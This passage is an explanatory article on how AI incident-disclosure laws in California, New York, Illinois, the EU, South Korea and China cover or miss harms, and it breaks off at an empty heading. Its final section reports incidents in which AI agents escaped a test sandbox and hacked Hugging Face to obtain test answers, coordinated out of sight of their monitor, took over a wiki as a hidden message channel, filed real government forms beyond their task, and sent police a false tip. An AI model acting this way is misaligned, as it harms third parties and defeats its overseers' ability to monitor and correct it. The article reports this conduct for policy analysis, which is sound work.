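# What AI disclosure laws limited to one jurisdiction reveal and hide about AI harms

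## What is mandatory AI transparency, and how does a border limit it?

Mandatory AI transparency is regulation that requires companies to disclose information about the AI systems they build or run. The best-known American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the act requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and the European Union has its AI Act.

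Lawmakers choose disclosure partly because they know so little about AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 requires them to produce evidence now that can inform later rules. How well this works depends on how closely the resulting record matches the harm AI does. Each law applies only as far as one government's authority, but AI products cross borders easily, so any single record covers only part of the harm, and readers need to know which part.

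A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to give specified information to a regulator, the public or both. AI disclosure duties come in three kinds. To illustrate them, suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions for a pharmacy chain.

An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did. For example, if a chatbot tells a customer to take twice the right dose of a medicine and the customer ends up in hospital, the company reports the date and what happened to the authority. A usage report describes how much people use a product, where, and for what. The company might report that three million people in the country used the chatbot in March, and that one conversation in twenty was about doses. A risk report describes the dangers a developer sees in its models and how it handles them. Before launch, the company might publish a document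 saying that the chatbot sometimes gets children's doses wrong, and that questions about them go to a pharmacist.

Each kind of disclosure is a poor substitute for the others. Thirty overdoses would produce the same incident reports whether a product had three million users or three thousand, and only usage figures would distinguish the two cases. SB 53 provides for incident reports and risk reports. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes risk reports that developers publish, summaries of risk from internal use that they file with the state's Office of Emergency Services, and incident reports that developers or members of the public can submit.

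### Which firms, which events, which places

The reach of a disclosure duty is the set of firms, events and places it covers. Harms outside that set can go unrecorded.

Legislators usually choose which firms to cover by size or activity. SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning those who "trained or initiated the training" of models above a high computing threshold, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A pharmacy chain that rents another company's model is not covered, even if its chatbot harms customers. Size can also affect what a covered firm must report. Developers earning less than $500 million face a less stringent transparency report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

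A law must also define which events have to be reported. SB 53 aims at catastrophic risk, and one customer's overdose falls well short of that. Some definitions also exclude near misses, which are events that could easily have caused harm but did not. According to the California Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in harm, so developers have no duty to report near misses in those categories.

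Place is the hardest of these limits to pin down, because an AI product can touch a jurisdiction in four separate ways:

- The developer has its base there.
- The developer trains the model there, or uses it there internally, perhaps long before any customer sees it.
- The developer, or another company, offers the product to people there.
- The harm falls there, possibly on somebody who never used the product.

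A developer's headquarters, its training site, its customers and the people its model harms can all be in different countries. A company based in California might train a model in a Norwegian data centre and sell subscriptions in Brazil, where a subscriber uses the model to trick a pensioner in Kenya out of her savings. A Kenyan law that applied only to developers based in Kenya would produce no report. One that covered any harm in Kenya would apply on paper, but the regulator in Nairobi would have to get a report from a company with no office, staff or customers in the country. The company might not even know that the victim was in Kenya.

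Legislators can combine several of these links. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as well as providers and deployers outside the EU whose system's output is used inside it. It also lists affected persons in the EU. It excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Read literally, this exclusion would cover a mishap in a European laboratory during development. California treats this early stage differently, as Goodwin notes that an SB 53 incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

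### From harm to record

A disclosure law's reach determines who must report and what they must report. Several other things must happen before a harm is recorded and can be counted.

First, a harm must occur that involves a firm the law covers. The firm must then learn both that the harm happened and that its system played a part. This step can easily fail. For example, a person whose loan application an AI model wrongly rejected may never find out that a model was involved, and so never complain. Once the firm knows, its staff judge whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, and two careful compliance departments may read the same definition differently. The firm then files the report or fails to. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI legislation, lists civil penalties for violations, which give developers a reason to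 file. But the SB 53 deadline runs from discovery, so it never starts for an incident the developer doesn't discover.

Under regulator-only reporting, firms report to an authority that does not publish the individual reports. California's approach falls between this and full publication. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

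The chain can be written as a multiplication. Let H be the number of harms that occur. Let c be the share that involve covered firms, d the share of those that the firms detect, j the share of detected harms that they judge reportable, and f the share of reportable harms that they file. The reported count R, the number of harms that appear in the record, is then

R = H × c × d × j × f

The public count is the number of filed reports multiplied by the share that the regulator publishes. If the regulator publishes none, the public count is zero, however many reports it has received. The limits on which firms and places the law covers mainly affect c, and the definition of a reportable event affects j. Detection depends on how hard firms look for harm and how visible it is.

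An invented example shows how this affects the figures. Region A has a disclosure duty and suffers 200 harms in a year. Half involve covered firms. The firms detect 40% of those, judge 75% of the detected harms reportable, and report all of these. Region B also suffers 200 harms but has no disclosure duty. The following year, harms in Region A fall to 160, while the firms there double their detection rate to 80%.

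| | Region A, year 1 | Region A, year 2 | Region B, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Involve a covered firm | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Detected by that firm | 40 | 64 | 0 |
| Judged reportable | 30 | 48 | 0 |
| Filed | 30 | 48 | 0 |

Harms in Region A fell by a fifth, but reports rose by 60% because the share of harms that made it through the whole chain doubled, from 15% to 30%. Somebody who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that AI had become more dangerous in Region A and that Region B was the safer place to live.

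An analyst who knew the shares could recover the true totals, since 30 divided by 0.15 is 200 harms and 48 divided by 0.30 is 160. But applying the first year's 15% to the second year would give an estimate of 320 harms, twice the true number. Region B's count can't be corrected this way, because a count of zero is compatible with any number of harms.

The shares in this arithmetic are averages over very different events. A firm is far more likely to learn of a death than of a mistaken refund, so reported harms are probably more serious than unreported ones. If so, scaling up the reports would misrepresent the typical harm even if it got the total right. The record can also overcount harms, because two companies may report the same event and, where a law covers near misses, some entries describe no harm.

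### Two older registers

AI disclosure laws are too new to show how these shares change over time. Much of the available evidence comes from American pollution reporting, particularly two registers.

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public register of toxic releases from industrial facilities. Congress created it in 1986, after a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A month after the disaster, it emerged that a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had leaked the same chemical at least 28 times, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Federal facilities and facilities in listed industries must report if they have at least ten full-time employees or the equivalent and handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. That amount is usually 25,000 pounds for a chemical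 the facility makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways, but far lower for the most persistent poisons, according to *RSEI and TRI Emissions Data* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the schedule in the EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, facilities send their own figures, drawn from readily available data, to the EPA and their state by 1 July. The EPA publishes preliminary results for each facility in mid-July and the complete dataset in October.

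The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) has collected data every year since 2010, mainly from facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and underground storage sites report. They calculate their emissions by methods set by regulation, and the EPA checks the figures, queries apparent errors and normally publishes the data seven to eight months after the deadline, according to the EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Anyone can look up a nearby plant on an online map. The EPA's *GHGRP and the U.S. Inventory of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* estimates that the programme covers roughly 85 to 90% of US emissions; it leaves out whole sectors such as agriculture. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of the reporting, and it has postponed the deadline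 for the 2025 figures to 10 March 2027 while it considers the comments, as the EPA (2026) announced in October.

The second year in Region A also has a real counterpart in the GHGRP, where a revised rule changed how oil and gas companies must count their methane. Santarsiero and Braun (2026), in *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data*, report that one industry consultant expected some companies' reported emissions to rise four- to tenfold under the new method, while another warned of an increase of roughly 16%. The gas producer EQT named the rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. These are forecasts and a company's own explanation, so they do not measure the size of the effect. But a change in counting can raise reported emissions even when actual emissions do not rise.

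Researchers treat the two registers as test cases because both have published figures for named facilities over many years and have thresholds that determine which facilities must report. Researchers can often observe the exempt facilities too. A separate federal inventory of air pollution covers more than 97,000 facilities, of which only about 10,000 also report to the TRI, according to the EPA. *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a study of power plants by Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang. Plants of all sizes already had to report key environmental measures before the GHGRP began, so the three economists could follow both the large plants it covered and the small ones it exempted, from 2004 to 2018.

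The standard method for such data is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change over the same period in a similar group that the rule doesn't cover. The uncovered group's change is an estimate of what would have happened to the covered group without the rule, so subtracting it from the covered group's change gives an estimate of the rule's effect. This requires that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and that the rule did not also affect the uncovered group.

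Applying this method to AI harms would require counting harms among firms and places with no duty to report in the same way as among those with one. Geography makes that count harder to obtain than it was for pollution. A factory's operator, chimney and register entry are all tied to one address. In the example above, the Californian company's headquarters, its data centre, its subscribers and the victim of the fraud are in four different countries, each of which could record the fraud differently or not at all.

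## What do the laws in force at the end of 2026 require, and who sees the reports?

Only one of the three American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53, is in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act contains two duties to report incidents, but one appears to cover nothing until December 2027 because of a delay agreed in 2026. South Korea and China also have reporting duties. Under all these AI laws, reports of individual incidents go to officials, and the public gets at most an anonymised yearly summary.

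### California

Under SB 53, the computing threshold for frontier developers is more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA. Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. Only "large frontier developers", whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model.

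The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

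A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Deception is the only listed incident that a developer must report even if nobody is harmed. A developer need not report the theft of a model's weights, for example, if nobody is hurt.

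The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The most urgent warnings may therefore go first to an agency that does not keep the state's record of AI incidents.

The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The act does not require the form to cover where the harm happened or how many people were hurt. Unless the office adds a question about location, or developers volunteer that information, nobody will be able to sort California's reports by country.

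Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential online portal where developers and members of the public file reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The anonymised yearly summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a harm reported only by a member of the public might never appear in the summary.

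Large developers must file summaries of internal-use risk with the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

Another provision of SB 53 could stop reports from reaching California. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those federal rules then complies with SB 53 by following them, even if they don't require it to send California anything.

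### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's computing and revenue thresholds and its four kinds of incident almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, who receives the reports and what else developers must file.

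New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The developer therefore can't wait for its own investigation to finish. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

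Reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. They are exempt from public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary is due from January 2028. The office may also consider requiring developers to report or publish more. A developer that chooses to follow a federal reporting rule instead must send New York copies of its reports when it sends them to federal authorities. California's version lacks this requirement.

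New York also requires large frontier developers to register by filing a statement of their owners, offices and contacts. They must renew it every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but outsiders won't be able to see what those developers report. Registration opened in November 2026, and the state attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit the same month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

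The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has the same duty to report an incident but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. It also allows 72 hours for reporting, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and they too are exempt from public records law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the agency to produce its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2029.

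Illinois's main new requirement is that, from January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

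These audits will provide limited information about incidents because the auditor checks compliance with the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could examine that process. But the act does not require the auditor to check that the developer told the state about every reportable incident.

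Because the three laws overlap, the same incident could also be counted more than once. If loss of control of a frontier model caused a death in Chicago in March 2027, the developer would report it in all three states. California and New York could each include it in their January 2028 summaries, and Illinois could include it a year later. Because the summaries are anonymised, a reader who added them up might count one death three times. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. That could help officials match duplicates, but the public would still see only totals.

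### The EU's two duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

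Article 55 gives no number of days. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that providers can sign to show that they comply. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
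- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

A theft of model weights that injures nobody can therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. Under the code, companies also report more detail than the American laws require, including the harm, the victims or affected group, the chain of events and any related data on near misses. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies may group similar incidents, so the AI Office could receive far fewer reports than there are incidents.

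A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, still has to obey Article 55 but has no fixed deadlines. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a date the 2026 amendments did not change. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Its definition of a serious incident is far broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days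 to report, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, and that authority notifies the Commission.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text, gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation does not change it. But the regulation delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), obligations for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Since the delay covers the classification rules themselves, the most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but has no high-risk systems to apply to until 2 December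 2027, though the amending regulation does not say so explicitly.

Many systems will stay outside Article 73 even after those dates. The amended text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The text also moves machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the act, including Article 73. An accident with an AI safety component in a factory robot would then fall under other product safety rules.

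The amendments also change who receives some of the reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. When the AI Office finds a breach or accepts binding commitments in these cases, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires anyone to publish the incident reports themselves.

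### US federal law

In mid-September 2026, federal law imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

Some older laws cover particular kinds of incident. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and federal laws add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

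The securities rule is unusual because it makes a named company's account of an incident public. But it applies only to public companies, and only to incidents that matter to investors. Merken and Scarcella note that a company may have no clear federal duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing if there was no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or violation of a rule for its industry.

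### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of AI systems above a computing threshold, which a decree sets at 10^26 operations, to assess and reduce risks and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Operators must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. In the terms used here, this submission is closer to a risk report than an incident report, because the act sets no deadline for telling the ministry about a particular event.

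China has no direct equivalent of SB 53, but two sets of rules can produce reports about AI. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The measures set no fixed deadline for these reports. Because they cover what is illegal, which in China includes political speech, the reports would be a poor guide to physical or financial harm.

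Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to network operators generally, including AI companies. Operators must report an incident that officials would rank as "relatively major" or worse within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Both deadlines are much shorter than those in the American and European AI laws. But the rules probably don't cover an AI model that gives a patient a dangerous answer without any failure of the network.

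### Which laws apply to harm abroad

The table sets out the main duties to report. All three American state laws also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

| Law | Who reports | What event | Link to the territory | Deadline | Recipient | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations) | Critical safety incident | None stated in the definitions or reporting rules | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
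| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028; list of registered large developers |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | None stated in the reporting rules; registration depends on the model being developed, deployed or operated in the state | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029; redacted audits from 2028 |
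| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Model on the EU market | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No incident reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, no practical effect until December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | System on the EU market; incident in a member state | 2 to 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No incident reports |
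| US securities rules, in force | Public companies | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Company subject to US securities reporting | 4 business days | Securities and Exchange Commission | The company's disclosure |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force | Operators of the largest AI systems | Results of risk management, not single incidents | Effect on the Korean market or users | None for an incident | Ministry of Science and ICT | No reports |
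| China's generative AI measures, in force | Providers of public services | Illegal content or use | Service offered to the public in mainland China | None fixed | Relevant authorities | No reports |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force | Network operators | Incident ranked "relatively major" or worse | Network or online service in mainland China | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace authorities, or sector regulators and police | No reports |

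Most of these laws specify which companies or products they cover, but not where the harm must occur. Suppose a Californian developer sells a frontier model in all three states and in the EU. One night in 2027, a hospital in Nairobi is using the model to control its drug pumps when the model stops following the staff's instructions, and a patient dies. Everybody agrees this was a loss of control.

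The model operates in New York, so the state's act applies to it, and the developer must report "any critical safety incident" that concerns it. The act does not limit this duty to incidents in New York, so on a literal reading the developer must report the Kenyan death. Illinois's rules on reporting incidents contain no territorial limit either.

It is less clear whether California requires a report. SB 53's definitions and reporting rules mention neither the place where a model operates nor the place where harm occurs. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court restated a presumption that state statutes do not govern events outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended them to. A developer could argue that this presumption removes any duty to report, because the patient died in Kenya. But the failure to report would happen in California, where the developer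 discovered the incident and would file the report.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies because the developer has placed the model on the EU market. The article does not specify where a serious incident must occur to be reportable, so it leaves open whether the developer has to report a death in Nairobi to the AI Office.

Article 73 is clearer for most high-risk systems. Providers must report an incident to the member state where it occurred, so they would not have to report one in Kenya. The new rule for systems that the AI Office supervises does not mention where the incident occurred. It requires providers to report "any serious incidents" to the AI Office, which then informs the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. Once high-risk rules apply, a company that makes both the model and the system could therefore have to report a death outside the EU, while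 a company that built a similar system on another company's model would not.

South Korea's act covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or Korean users. China's rules apply only to services or networks in mainland China. Neither country would require a report of this death just because the same model was available there.

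## What happened when the AI incidents of 2026 met these laws?

The death in Nairobi is invented, but AI models did intrude on outsiders several times in 2026. Four of these incidents are useful for comparing the laws. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was responsible for two, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for the other two. None of the four is known to have injured anyone. OpenAI told EU authorities about both of its incidents, but California officials concluded that the more serious one fell below the state's reporting threshold.

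### The four incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

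It is less clear how well OpenAI was monitoring its models. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees were unaware of the breach for several days. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, summarises an August talk by two OpenAI employees. According to this summary, copies of the models had been coordinating with one another, and the monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour missed it. The coordination came to light about two months later, through an unrelated outage.

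The other OpenAI incident began in the spring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their developer did not intend. A European Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when it had done so.

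Anthropic's two incidents involved online forms. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that a department official said its systems were never compromised.

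In the other case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to remember seeing somebody near the scene who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

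The police made the tip public on 9 October, before Anthropic published its own account, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out later that day and covers both incidents and some others. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and chose not to name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The State Department, the police and journalists identified the agencies.

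| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | When officials learned of it | When the public learned of it | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July | Hugging Face; OpenAI says its security team also found it | Local police before 21 July; EU authorities by 18 September at the latest | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | California: none, according to the state. EU: Article 55, but lawyers disagree |
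| German wiki | Two months, starting in the spring | Outside researchers | EU authorities, on a date the Commission will not give | By 5 September | Probably Article 55; neither side has said |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, in late September | State Department on 8 October; White House task force on 9 October | 9 October | No clear duty |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | Philadelphia police on 7 October | 9 October | No clear duty |

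Most of the delay in reporting the false tip came before any legal deadline could have started. The tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. If the tip had been a reportable incident and Anthropic had told the state authorities on the same day as the police, it would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. Neither law would have penalised the 72 days before that, though the police called the whole two-month delay unacceptable.

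The missing filing date matters more for the wiki incident. The Next Web cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly disclosed it. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied, it passed before 5 September, and OpenAI met it only if it had already filed a confidential report. But the deadline may not have applied, because nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, and that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI.

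### Why California's law did not require a report

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained in July why it might not. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require types of actual harm that the breach did not cause. The only remaining kind is deception of the developer, and an incident must meet all three of its elements to qualify.

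The models would have to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions, but they may have been trying every available way to solve the task, and in July there was no public evidence on whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this requirement, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and did not plan an attack on a real company. Finally, the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since the breach did limited financial damage and injured nobody.

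They also object that, under the law, a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it has any duty to report. Often nobody can answer those questions without the information that a report is supposed to provide. This criticism of the definition seems right to us, though a much looser definition would cover many trivial events.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not have required a report either, had they been in force. A database that no law required did record the breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's public AI incident monitor, lists it as an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack.

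### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, records that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to.

Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. He cites Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of models already on the market to report serious incidents. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, so in his view there was no clear channel for reporting what happened.

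Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, reach the opposite conclusion about this breach but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Their conclusion has some support in the text of the act and in the facts.

One argument that Article 55 applied to the incident is that one of the two models running OpenAI's agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. OpenAI therefore had duties under the article as that model's provider, and the article does not require an incident to happen in commercial use. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion primarily to the other model, an internal research model that the company says it never intended to release.

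Another argument is that the testing exemption does not cover a model that has broken into another company's servers, because the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions and the model is acting in the real world. But the act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose in order to gather data, which fits a planned trial much better than an escape. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test environment that was supposed to be contained.

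Even if Article 55 applied, the incident would have to meet the act's definition of a serious incident. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models might count as serious harm to property, but this is not obvious. The code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary and can't extend the act.

The case for a duty to report seems to depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have been much weaker if only the research model had been involved, which matters because many of the most demanding tests take place before release. OpenAI's decision to notify the authorities does not show that it had to, because a company may report simply to be safe. act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so reporting as a precaution carries little risk. It is also unclear whether the duty applied to the wiki, because neither OpenAI nor the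 Commission has said publicly whether the agents there ran on a released model.

Küsters wants the Commission to use the code, guidance or a separate mechanism to settle how companies should report serious incidents that happen during testing before release. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

The EU therefore holds reports on two incidents caused by OpenAI, a Californian company, while California's law did not require a report on the larger one. This difference comes from the laws' definitions and from OpenAI's choice to notify, but somebody who compared only the two official records might conclude that OpenAI's models had caused more trouble in Europe.

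### Proposals to change the rules

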